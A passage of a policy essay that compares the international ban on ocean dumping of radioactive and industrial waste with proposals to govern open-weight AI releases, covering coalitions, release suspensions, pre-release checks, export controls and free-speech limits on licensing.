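Very few governments had to change what they were doing. By 1982 only Britain, Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands were still dumping at the Atlantic site, and Britain accounted for 35 of the 45 petabecquerels that all countries had put into the Atlantic. Japan and the United States had plans to dump but were not doing so. A campaign that stopped the British programme therefore stopped most of the acknowledged dumping.

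These governments could also keep the waste on land. Storage cost money, but no power station had to close when dumping stopped. By 1993 Britain said it had no intention of dumping and only wanted to keep the option. Wilkie explains that officials were thinking of the huge boilers in Britain's oldest nuclear power stations, most of which were on the coast. Towing the boilers out to sea would have been far cheaper than cutting them up and burying the pieces. Giving up that future saving was much easier than cancelling an active dumping programme would have been.

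Most of the countries that voted for the ban gave up nothing by doing so. They had never dumped radioactive waste and had no plans to start, but currents could carry other countries' waste towards their fisheries. This made them easy to recruit and hard to persuade to change their votes, because the dumping countries could offer them little other than to stop dumping.

Greenpeace drew attention to the risk. Its first encounter with a dumping ship, the *Gem*, in 1978 got little notice, even though a falling barrel smashed one of the campaigners' dinghies, but Greenpeace came back every summer with more boats. When crews turned fire hoses on the dinghies, it found pilots who could dodge the water, and when the dumpers built cages around the platforms, activists used the cages to climb aboard. From 1983 it also attended the treaty meetings as an observer, and for several years it sent every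 government a commentary on the agenda beforehand. This work probably mattered as much as the protests at sea, because small delegations rarely have anyone to read the technical papers.

The 1993 vote also followed a scandal. In October, Greenpeace caught Russia discharging 237,000 gallons of liquid radioactive waste into the Sea of Japan. A few weeks later Japan voted for the ban, though it had opposed the 1983 suspension and had once planned to dump in the Pacific. The discharge may not have decided Japan's vote, but it put Japan in the same position as the countries that had objected to its own plan.

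Britain, France and Belgium had already promised under the regional treaties for the Northeast Atlantic not to dump for 15 years, so opting out of the global ban would not have let them resume. Wilkie adds that Britain was urging Japan to stop whaling, and that ignoring an international decision it disliked would have made this awkward. The regional promise came from a small group that included the main dumpers, and it made the worldwide ban much easier for them to accept.

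### Phasing out chemical waste by a fixed date

The parties dealt differently with two other practices, incineration at sea and the dumping of industrial waste. In incineration at sea, specially built ships burned liquid chemical waste far from land. The parties agreed in 1978 to regulate it as an interim method, but the company running the ships was investing in expansion. In October 1988 the parties resolved to re-evaluate the practice (Hansard, 1988), aiming to end it by the close of 1994. According to a resolution in a compendium by the Marine Mammal Commission, the parties agreed in 1990 to stop dumping industrial waste by 31 December 1995, and to try for earlier dates nationally or regionally.

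In November 1993 the parties made both bans binding, and Parmentier reports that they did so unanimously. Britain abstained on radioactive waste at the same meeting but fully supported these two bans, and told the other governments that it had already ended both practices (Hansard, 1993).

The deadlines gave companies a reason to build alternatives and a date by which to finish them. With radioactive waste, the parties suspended dumping first and then spent ten years arguing about whether to stop for good. But the deadlines may not be the only reason the vote was easier. Chemical companies had also found that some of the waste was worth money. Makers of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, had dumped their waste in the North Sea until campaigners pursued their ships, and Parmentier says the industry later boasted of its profits from recycling it. Governments can set a firm end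 date when they already agree that a practice should end. They did not agree about radioactive waste in 1983 and 1985, but asking for a study was a way to get the ships to stop.

### Did politics override the science?

Critics of the ban on dumping radioactive waste argue that governments ignored their own experts. Sjoblom and Linsley stress that the technical evidence pointed to no significant harm. British studies had found that the deep ocean might be the best practicable option for some categories of waste, and one official told Wilkie that ruling it out would be irresponsible because other methods might do more harm. The ban did harm if land disposal exposes workers or neighbours to more radiation than dumping would have exposed anyone to.

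The order of events supports this criticism. The parties suspended dumping before the expert review and kept it suspended when the review did not support the suspension. They also objected that almost all the panel's members had an interest in dumping, but that did not show the panel's conclusions were wrong.

The second panel's final statement did, however, name technical differences between sea and land. Radioactive material in seawater can cross borders, and packages on the seabed are hard to monitor or retrieve. An assessment that counts only the expected dose gives these differences little weight. A government may reasonably pay more to keep waste where it can correct a mistake, even if it thinks a mistake is unlikely. So politics did decide the matter, but much of the decision was about how much control is worth, which cannot be calculated with a dose model.

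The Brent Spar dispute is a harder test because the campaigners got an important fact wrong. The Brent Spar was a floating oil store in the North Sea that Shell no longer needed. Shell planned to sink it in the deep Atlantic, and the British government approved the plan. Greenpeace activists occupied it in 1995, lowered a rudimentary probe down a vent pipe, and calculated that up to 5,000 tonnes of oil might still be on board. A later survey for Shell found about 100 tonnes, and Greenpeace publicly admitted its mistake.

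The dates suggest that Greenpeace's false estimate played a small part at most in the campaign's success. On 9 June the North Sea environment ministers agreed, with reservations from Britain and Norway, that disused installations should go to land for re-use or disposal. They said that even an installation emptied of hazardous material might threaten the sea. Greenpeace gave its estimate to the British media only on 16 June, when the consumer boycott of Shell was already well under way. Shell gave up the plan four days later. Parmentier cites a review of more than 40 newspaper articles to argue that the press almost ignored the estimate, although the reviewer, Chris Rose, was also a Greenpeace campaigner. The estimate could still have influenced Shell in those last four days.

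The better criticism of the campaign is that sinking one cleaned-out buoy in deep water would probably have done little damage. Tony Rice, a deep-sea biologist who defended the plan, expected the impact to be negligible. Greenpeace was more concerned about the precedent, since more than a hundred other installations could have followed. That is a sound reason to oppose a first case, but the public mostly heard about this buoy and its oil.

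Later events support the ministers. In January 1998 Shell decided to turn the Brent Spar into part of a quay near Stavanger in Norway. By Parmentier's account, dumping was the worst of the seven shortlisted options on everything except perhaps cost. Between the 1995 suspension and Parmentier's article in 1999, operators brought 18 installations ashore and dumped none. The pressure that began with this one badly measured buoy led the Northeast Atlantic governments to ban the dumping of steel installations later in 1998. They allowed exceptions for concrete structures and for the footings of the heaviest steel ones, because engineers might not be able to remove them safely. Greenpeace itself had accepted that 22 large concrete platforms could stay where they were.

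### What each group wants from open weights

The politics of open weights differ from those of dumping, and China is the most important case. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi turned next to security and control, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

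China gains a lot from releasing AI models openly. Free models put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring business to Chinese cloud companies and undercut expensive American services. American chip controls leave Chinese companies without enough processors to serve every customer themselves, so they lose less by letting others run the models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the free releases to Huawei's earlier strategy in telecoms, in which a cheap product leads countries to depend on the other products sold with it.

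Webster thinks the Chinese government could stop these releases, so officials must have judged the risk of past ones acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, since the state already monitors China's internet closely and the largest models can require millions of dollars of hardware. A cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely to change them.

China shows signs of moving away from open release. In July, its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and one option was to bar public release altogether. Reuters reported the talks, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later described them (CNAS, 2026). In October 2026, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treated Beijing's new draft export controls as a possible turn away from its long support for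 open models. Export controls are not a safety agreement, and Beijing may mainly want to keep an advantage. Still, withholding a model for commercial or strategic reasons keeps it from criminals just as well as withholding it for safety.

American companies are divided. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models to the open-source software that runs most of the internet, and argues that customers want to own what they build and avoid being tied to one supplier. It also concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer cannot control them after release. The letter appears on the websites of Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft rents out computing power and Nvidia sells the chips, so both can profit from a model whoever made it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that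 rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in developing them.

Companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial interest in restricting open ones, because a free rival limits what they can charge. Their safety arguments may still be right, but other governments will discount them, much as the dumping treaty's parties discounted a panel of experts with an interest in dumping. Companies don't divide neatly into open and closed, since OpenAI has published both kinds of model.

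Researchers and open-source developers mostly want to keep their access to open models. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that if the United States cut its developers off from foreign open models, people elsewhere would keep improving those models without them. This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but not against limits adopted jointly by the main countries that publish models.

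### Has the coalition reversed?

The states that pushed for the dumping ban had nothing to gain from dumping, but many states without a leading AI company gain from open models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Nineteen of the 40 start from an existing open model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so 23 use weights that someone else published. A general ban on open weights would take away the models those 23 projects build on, so their governments would probably vote against it in a vote like the one in 1983.

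Governments that cannot train their own models also have reason to fear depending on foreign suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of the open-model company Reflection, reports that three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests that American businesses' products send to hosted models. These governments may see an open model as their only protection against higher prices or a foreign order to cut them off. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns Europeans that uncritical use of Chinese open models replaces one dependency with another. If China stops releasing models, foreign users will keep the weights they have but get no better ones from it.

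On a general ban, the coalition is therefore the reverse of the one on dumping. A rule that covered only the most dangerous models would divide these states less predictably. A ministry adapting a model to the national language doesn't need help with virology, and the country's hospitals may be less able than an American bank to withstand an AI-assisted cyberattack. Such a country uses the open developer's models but could also be harmed by their release. The neighbours of dumping states were not in that position, because they had no use for the waste. But general ability and dangerous ability often grow together, so a rule against dangerous models may still keep the best general models from these countries.

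One condition that helped the dumping ban does hold for AI. Few companies can publish a model near the frontier, and most of them are in China or the United States. An agreement between those two governments would cover most releases of such models, even if many other countries never signed.

A holdout would do far more damage to an agreement on AI releases than to a ban on dumping. Belgium accounted for about 5% of the radioactivity that countries dumped in the Atlantic. If only Belgium had continued, at its usual rate, the ban would still have prevented about 95% of the dumping. But if one developer publishes the weights of a model that can do what all the others are withholding, the ability is available everywhere. The parties to the dumping treaty could tolerate Russia's refusal to accept their ban. An agreement on releases would not work if China or the United States refused, so each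 of them has a strong bargaining position.

### What could replace a public release

The countries that dumped waste could agree to stop because they could put it somewhere else. The closest equivalent for AI is to let people use a model without releasing it to everyone, either through the developer's servers or through downloads limited to vetted users. Britain paid for its own storage on land, but if a developer keeps a model on its servers, the burden falls on the users, who have to depend on the developer. Those users include the governments whose votes an agreement would need.

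Hosted access will not satisfy these countries if another government can end it overnight. In June 2026 an American order took Anthropic's two most advanced models out of service for almost three weeks, and governments planning to rely on such a service will have noticed. A serious offer would therefore include contracts with several suppliers, a long notice period before any cut-off and perhaps computers inside the user's own country. Hosting models on local computers makes theft of the weights more likely, so the developer would have to protect them there as well as at home.

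Somebody also has to pay for access in poorer countries. A similar problem arose at the 1993 meeting, when Russia's environment minister said that Russia might need "one or two dumpings" until it had storage on land, but could stop by the end of 1994 with enough foreign help. The parties refused to delay the ban but called on other countries to help build the storage. Countries with leading AI companies could likewise pay for hosted access, or for training safer open models in languages that the market neglects. This would cost them far less than most of the harms they warn about.

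As another substitute, a developer could keep its best model on its servers and publish the weights a year later, after defenders have had time to prepare. States without AI laboratories would still get a capable model to build on, though an older one. Delay protects better against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, because companies can repair software in months, while a country may take years to build up vaccine production.

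Sceptics reply that restricting access to a model doesn't contain its abilities for long. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair software flaws before attackers had anything similar. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same code by running several older open models in parallel. The institute favours open models, and flaws are easier to find when the searcher already knows which code contains them. Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on vetted access to contain an ability. Vetted access can still give defenders a head start if they act quickly.

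### Suspending releases pending a study

If governments can't agree on a permanent rule, they could copy the 1983 suspension and hold back certain releases while experts study them. They would need to decide beforehand how the suspension would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight treaties and agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most dealt only with how a single state could leave.

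Finke considers a limit on the computing power used for training, not on release, but the choices are similar. A fixed end date is easy to verify but may arrive before the risk has fallen. Ending the limit when experts agree it is safe tracks the risk better, but governments may distrust the experts or disagree with them about which risks matter. Finke recommends a fixed period. Governments would set up a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. A government could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest builders have taken about that long to complete a leading data centre, so the remaining members would have time to respond to a new competitor.

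Closed models' whole lead over open-weight ones is about four months. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. If every leading open developer waited another twelve months before releasing a model's weights, defenders would have 16 to 19 months between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and its open equivalent. If one developer did not join, defenders would have only four to seven months. A government that left with four months' notice would give the others time to speed up repairs but not to finish them.

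Delay hurts a developer more than it hurt the dumpers. Waste can be stored for ten years and then dumped, but a model held back for ten years is worthless, and even one year may lose it most of its users. So the suspension should cover only models above an agreed level of danger and have a short, fixed term. The experts should be asked a question they can answer in that time, such as whether an altered version of a model gives untrained people substantial help with a specific biological task. Whether open release is safe is too broad a question, and would probably produce another report that both sides could cite in their favor.

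The governments should also settle what happens if the study is inconclusive. After 1985 the suspension of dumping continued, which was tolerable because storage was cheap. A suspension of model releases should lapse unless governments vote to renew it on new evidence, because otherwise developers will have little reason to accept it. Companies may save up models and publish them all on the day the suspension ends. Governments could reduce this risk by allowing the release of each model as it passes its tests, instead of waiting for a common date.

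### The diplomatic initiatives of November 2026

Governments launched or proposed several AI agreements in November 2026, but none of the published commitments would stop a developer from releasing weights. The table draws on The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* and a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office.

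| Initiative | What it commits states to | Who is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Nothing yet. António Guterres asked for a global framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year | Addressed to all countries |
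| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Nothing yet. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Britain will seek agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 |

The two countries that publish most of the leading open models have not signed the Paris Call. Its promise of outside testing could still be useful if the signatories agreed to test models before release and share their methods, since a later suspension would need both. The UN process would include the states that rely on open models, so it is the best place to negotiate access for them, but it is also the most likely to be slow.

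The G20 includes China and the United States, as well as large users of open models such as India and Brazil. Britain could use the Manchester Compact to make a request as specific as Spain's 1983 resolution. That resolution, also non-binding, named one practice and asked governments to stop it during a review. The equivalent would be a twelve-month hold on publishing models above an agreed danger level, with guaranteed hosted access for countries that the hold would disadvantage. Much of the American case for open weights rests on the fear that China will take over the market if American developers hold back. A hold that applied to both countries at once would address that fear, unlike one limited to the signatories of the Paris Call.

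## Checking compliance and responding to breaches

If governments agreed to hold back dangerous models for a year, they would need a way to know whether developers were complying. The dumping treaties leave most monitoring to the states themselves. The national authorities that issue permits also record what they have allowed, and each party reports to IMO every year, but IMO has no inspectors to check the reports. This works reasonably well for governments that dump openly, but the Soviet Union, which put more radioactivity into the sea than all other countries together, hid its dumping from the other parties for about 15 years.

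### What the yearly reports can show

By autumn 2024, 42 parties (42% of the total) had reported on the permits they issued in 2021, and 30 (30%) had reported for 2022, according to the London Convention and Protocol's *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting* (2024). Fifty-one parties had sent nothing for any year from 2018 to 2022, the same number as in the previous count. The 2022 figure was provisional because parties could still send late reports until the end of January 2025. It may also contain an error, since the breakdown by treaty adds up to 26 states instead of 30.

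Many of the states that did not report probably have nothing to declare, so these figures don't mean that half the parties dump in secret. A state that issued no permits should still send a "nil report", but the online reporting system may have deterred some of them, because a consultant was still working on its nil-report function in 2024. Ten of the 51 had not told the secretariat whom to contact, which suggests a shortage of staff more than a cover-up.

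Fuller reporting would give a better picture of licensed dumping, which the United States complained was hard to track. It would do little to expose unlicensed dumping, because each state writes its own report. As late as 1989, Soviet experts declared that their country "has not dumped, is not dumping and does not plan to dump" radioactive waste at sea. Soviet officials would presumably have repeated this in any report they filed that year.

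### Watching the European dumping ships

European governments accepted closer checks on their radioactive waste. Each supervised its own dumping until 1977, when the OECD set up a joint system run by its Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Hagen and Ruegger describe how the system worked. The participating countries first agreed on common standards. Before each operation, the government planning it told the others the detailed conditions, and they checked these against the standards. During the operation, an NEA representative worked alongside the dumping country's escorting officer, who was in charge of supervision. Afterwards the countries reviewed the operation and recommended improvements. The NEA also reviewed the dumpsite every five years.

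This system was much better than yearly reports because someone from outside the dumping country saw the plan before the ship sailed and could compare it with what the crew did. But these outsiders came from an organisation that the dumping countries belonged to, and they checked whether an operation followed the rules, not whether it should take place. The system also covered only countries that had agreed to take part, so it did not cover the Soviet Union, which was not in the OECD.

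Even Britain's record is disputed. *Russian Dumping in the Sea of Japan* (Lavine, 1996) repeats a charge that British authorities did not carry out the impact studies or issue the permits that the Convention required. The charge needs better evidence, because Lavine reports it second-hand and dates the end of British dumping to 1985, three years after the last operation.

### How the Soviet dumping came to light

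The Convention became binding on the Soviet Union on 29 January 1976, according to *Russian Dumping of Radioactive Wastes in the Sea of Japan* (McCullagh, 1996). Soviet ships kept dumping in the Arctic and the northwest Pacific without telling the other parties. In Sjoblom and Linsley's inventory, Arctic dumping makes up about 90 of the 137 petabecquerels that countries have reported worldwide. Besides the reactors that still held fuel, the navy sank ten reactors without fuel and thousands of containers. Many of these went into the fjords of Novaya Zemlya, where the dumpsites are 12 to 135 metres deep, according to the IAEA, compared with about 4,000 metres at the site the European ships used.

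Not all of the Soviet dumping broke the treaty. Sjoblom and Linsley note that most of the high-level waste went into the sea before 1972, when the Convention did not yet exist. The clearest violation came in 1981, when the Soviet Union sank a submarine with two fuelled reactors, because high-level waste had been on the Convention's black list from the start. The Soviet Union could have lawfully dumped low-level waste after 1976 with permits, reports and a suitable site, but it concealed the operations and used sites that the IAEA considers did not meet its rules on depth and location.

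In 1991, Greenpeace published a report and a rough map of the northern dumpsites, which prompted the parties to demand a full account from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union collapsed before it gave one, so they repeated the demand to Russia in 1992. That October, President Boris Yeltsin appointed a commission under Aleksei Yablokov, and on 2 April 1993 the government published the commission's findings in a white paper. Norway and Russia had meanwhile set up a joint expert group, which sent research cruises to the dumping areas.

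The treaty gave other governments a right to ask questions, and Russia eventually answered them. But no part of the reporting system had uncovered the dumping, and the answers might have come much later if the Soviet state had survived. In arms control, too, breaches commonly come to light outside the official system. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had gone undetected under a treaty without inspections. Even where inspectors exist, outsiders may have to tell them where to look. IAEA inspectors went in and established that Iran had broken its obligations only after an Iranian opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002.

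### The tanker in the Sea of Japan

The dumping continued after the white paper. Greenpeace read in a Russian government report that disposal at sea would continue until 1997, and in October 1993 it sent a ship, the *Pegasus*, to wait off Japan. On 16 October the Russian navy tanker TNT-27 arrived with 900 tonnes of liquid low-level waste. The next morning the crew began piping it into the sea, and Greenpeace filmed them from about 15 metres away. A few days earlier, Yeltsin had signed a declaration in Tokyo calling the dumping of radioactive waste a grave concern.

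By Lavine's account, the anger in Japan surprised Russian officials, who had said openly that dumping would continue until they could afford treatment plants. The tankers TNT-27 and TNT-5 were both full, and TNT-5 was in such poor condition that towing it risked an accident. The environment ministry had approved the dumping because it judged that a leak in the harbour would be worse.

Russia's dumping was less clearly illegal than the reaction to it suggests. The suspensions of 1983 and 1985 were not binding, and the Convention still allowed the dumping of low-level waste with a special permit. Lavine finds that Russia broke the rules on procedure by pouring the waste out unpackaged and notifying the IAEA instead of IMO. Russia's own nuclear inspectorate also complained that the wrong agency had given permission. McCullagh thinks Russia's conduct fits plausible readings of the rules, partly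 because of the exemption for state vessels.

Russia notified the IAEA by letter on 9 October, eight days before the dumping, but the agency did not pass the letter on until afterwards. If it had done so at once, Japan might have been able to raise the matter with Yeltsin in person. IAEA representatives said they had no duty to circulate the letter, though senior officials privately admitted they had been too slow.

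Russia had planned to dump another 800 cubic metres within weeks. Japan's foreign minister telephoned his Russian counterpart, warned that the two countries' new relationship would crumble and hinted at money for waste treatment. A day later Russia called off the second operation. No international body ruled on the first dumping or threatened sanctions.

Surveys immediately after the dumping, six months later and more than a year and a half later found no measurable rise in radiation in the Sea of Japan, so the size of the harm does not explain why Russia backed down. Television pictures, the timing of Yeltsin's visit and a wealthy neighbour's offer of help are better explanations. Most of these conditions would be missing if a country dumped waste far from any rich state and nobody filmed it.

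### Which state must act against a ship

The Convention requires its rules to be enforced by the state where the ship loads the waste, the state whose flag the ship flies and the state in whose waters the dumping takes place. Every party must also prevent and punish breaches, but McCullagh objects that a party that fails to do so faces no consequences. In the TNT-27 case, Russia had loaded the waste and owned the ship, so it would have had to punish its own navy.

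When several states are responsible, each may also expect another to act. At the 2024 meeting of the London Convention and Protocol parties, Greenpeace asked whether any party had reported the disposal of the wreck of the *Wakashio*, a Panama-flagged ship with a Japanese operator that ended up in Mauritian waters. Japan answered that when a ship loads waste in a country outside the treaties, the dumping vessel's flag state must issue the permit, and that this vessel had not flown Japan's flag. The meeting record does not identify any state that issued a permit.

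The Convention gives governments little basis for taking each other to court. In 1978 the parties adopted an amendment that set out procedures for settling disputes, but it takes effect only once two-thirds of them accept it. By 2024 only 20 of the 87 had, none of them since 1996. McCullagh saw more promise in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has compulsory procedures for settling disputes and refers to global dumping rules. That convention didn't come into force until November 1994, a year after the TNT-27 affair.

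The Protocol has a Compliance Group, which mainly helps states that fall behind on their obligations. Each of the five UN regions can supply three members, but after the 2024 elections only ten of the fifteen seats were filled, and Eastern Europe had no members. A related project addresses barriers to compliance through training and workshops, including one in Madagascar in May 2024 that South Korea paid for. Canada suggested that other parties could learn from Madagascar, a new party that was already sending reports.

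Help of this kind suits a government that lacks the staff to fill in a form. It would not have stopped the Soviet navy, which knew what it was dumping and chose to hide it. Russia has not joined the Protocol in any case.

### How Russia came to accept the ban

When the parties banned all radioactive dumping in November 1993, Russia opted out, so it could still legally dump low-level waste under the old rules. Its declaration of February 1994, which McCullagh quotes, nevertheless promised to "continue its endeavors" to keep dumping from polluting the sea. According to *Low-Level Liquid Radioactive Waste Treatment at Murmansk, Russia*, it managed to comply with the ban, mainly by storing the waste in tanks and on ships.

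This was a temporary solution, and Russia wanted foreign help with a permanent one. In the Far East it asked for part of a $100 million fund that Japan had promised for dismantling nuclear weapons. Japan first offered a used chemical tanker, which Russia turned down in January 1994 because the ship could not withstand the cold and its deck was too thin to protect the crew. That June the two governments agreed on a treatment plant, with a Japanese grant that Lavine puts at $70 million. They hoped to finish it by the end of the year. In January 1995 the talks broke down over new Russian demands, and by July the governments still had not chosen a builder.

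Russia's own pilot plant was processing half a litre an hour. Running nonstop, it would have treated about 4.4 cubic metres a year, while dismantling submarines alone produced an estimated 5,000 tonnes. Whenever a deal stalled, officials in the Far East warned that they might have to dump again. Lavine concluded in 1996 that only the promise of Japanese money was keeping Russia from dumping and that the ban had little substance.

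A cheaper project in the northwest did better, though slowly. In 1994, Norway, the United States and Russia agreed to enlarge a treatment plant at the icebreaker base in Murmansk from 1,200 to 5,000 cubic metres a year. Bellona (1999), a Norwegian environmental group, put the cost at $3.5 million and reported that the plant still did not work after many missed deadlines. Nilsen (2001) put the cost at more than $4 million and said Norway and the United States paid it, while *The Murmansk Initiative-RF* says all three countries shared it. Bellona and Nilsen both say the political aim was to get Russia to sign the Convention. Russia was already a party, so the real aim must have been to get it to accept the ban.

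In 2005, Russia formally promised to stop dumping radioactive waste at sea, more than eleven years after opting out of the ban. Nuclear Engineering International reported that all 81 parties to the Convention had now made that promise.

Foreign aid probably helped persuade Russia to accept the ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea. Russia had said that it could not give up dumping until it could treat the waste, and it accepted the ban after other countries had helped it build a plant. But it had stopped dumping in 1993, long before the Murmansk upgrade was working, so the promise of aid and the fear of another scandal are more likely reasons for stopping than the plant itself. The American delegate, David Colson, told the 1993 meeting that a country able to pay for new nuclear vessels could pay for waste storage too. He may have been right, but it was worth spending a few million dollars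 to remove Russia's main excuse.

### Why checks on AI models must come before release

Outsiders took years to learn about the reactors dumped in the Kara Sea, but they usually learn about an open-weight release within minutes, because the developer announces it. Learning this quickly is much less useful to a regulator than it sounds, because the whole model is released at once and no later load remains to be stopped. Exposing TNT-27's dumping came too late to stop the first 900 tonnes, but in time to stop the next load.

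The checks have to come before the upload, so the European system of 1977 is a better guide than the yearly reports. A developer planning a release would send its test results to the governments in the agreement, and an expert from another country's AI safety institute would attend the worst-case tests. After the release, the governments would review whether the tests had missed anything. Since only a few companies can build a model near the frontier, a missing report would be much easier to notice than it is among the 101 parties to the dumping treaties.

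The observer could confirm that the published model is the one tested without having a copy of the weights. The developer can compute a hash of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single weight. If the published file gives a different code, the developer has released something else. Companies may still object to letting foreign experts watch. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for checking compliance with the biological weapons treaty because it might expose proprietary information. Showing observers only the tests and their results, not the training methods, would answer part of this objection.

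Secret transfers are much harder to catch. A company could hand its weights to a foreign partner or an army, or a thief could copy them, and nobody outside would notice. Radioactive waste at least leaves traces that a research ship can measure. One possible check comes from START I, a treaty on American and Russian nuclear missiles. Inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and searched every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

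The equivalent for AI would be a limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If those machines could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model over the network would take 100 days. The limit would be harder to set for a busy service, because its ordinary answers also amount to a lot of data. It would also not stop someone from physically removing a disk.

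Distillation from a model's answers is harder still to catch, because every request can look like normal use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's October report that others had tried this on an industrial scale. Anthropic pointed to the large volume of requests, and its response included stopping users from editing conversation history. Someone who spread the requests over many accounts and a longer period would be harder to detect.

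An agreement should also protect people who report breaches, because technical checks will miss some. In the older cases, Greenpeace, defectors and an opposition group detected many of the breaches. For AI, the most likely source of a report is an employee who knows that a company has skipped its tests or sent a file abroad.

### Where a government can intervene

Rules are best applied to the developer, which has the only copies of a model before release. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how fast this can work. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the order required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The order was effective but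 crude, because it cut off Americans too. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points.

American export law has tended to restrict private transfers of model weights more than publication. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the export of some closed weights but exempted published ones, as *The Open Weight Paradox* points out. Under such a rule, a company needs a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

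Extending export controls to published weights would close the gap, but an article in Just Security argues that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access. It also argues that the controls would do little about misuse at home. These are strong objections to controlling all open models, but weaker ones to requiring a licence for the few that exceed an agreed danger level, because the purpose of that rule is to prevent unrestricted access.

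Companies that rent out computing power are a second control point. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule can slow the training of large models, but it does not govern what developers do with finished ones. It may encourage open release, since a shortage of processors is one reason Chinese companies let others run their models.

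Hosting sites such as Hugging Face are a third. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act. They can refuse a file that has not passed its tests or take down a stolen one. According to Lawfare, Americans were debating in September 2026 whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury Secretary said sanctions were "on the table". Zhou reports that by mid-October the United States was relying on narrower measures, such as keeping Chinese models out of government purchases, and had not banned the models or put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation.

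The weakness of relying on hosting sites is that anyone can set up another one abroad. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad controls may move activity to other jurisdictions and leave governments knowing less about where models go. Another Just Security article questions whether controls can succeed when developers on every continent share and adapt open models, but says they may buy time.

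The rule that Japan cited over the *Wakashio* offers a partial answer. When a ship loads waste in a country outside the treaties, the duty to issue a permit passes to the ship's flag state. Similarly, if a developer's country is not in an AI agreement, the country where a site hosts the model could take over the duty to check it. Major sites in member countries would then refuse unchecked models from outside. Determined attackers would still download them from sites in the developer's own country, but many casual users would not, and software companies would hesitate to build on a model that the main sites refused.

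### Free speech and licences to publish

In the United States, requiring permission to publish model weights may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when export rules stopped the mathematician Daniel Bernstein from publishing an encryption program without a license. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. Source code has a better claim to protection than weights do, since programmers read it to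 learn how a program works, and nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. But researchers do study weights to find out what a model has learned, and they often publish weights as part of their research.

A regulator can reduce the legal risk by designing the licence as if model weights were protected speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, to go to court to keep a film off the screen, and to carry the burden of proof there. A release licence with a fixed deadline and reasons for any refusal would meet part of this standard, but the regulator would also have to win a fast hearing before a judge to block a release. Such a system would be slower to block a dangerous model than one that let an official do so by letter, but a court would be less likely to strike it down. It would also protect developers from a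 government that used safety as a pretext.

The constitutional limit applies only to the American government, but an agreement would still need American participation. The other members would therefore have to accept a licence that an American judge could overturn, after which the weights would be available in their countries too.

### Would help persuade developers who stay outside?

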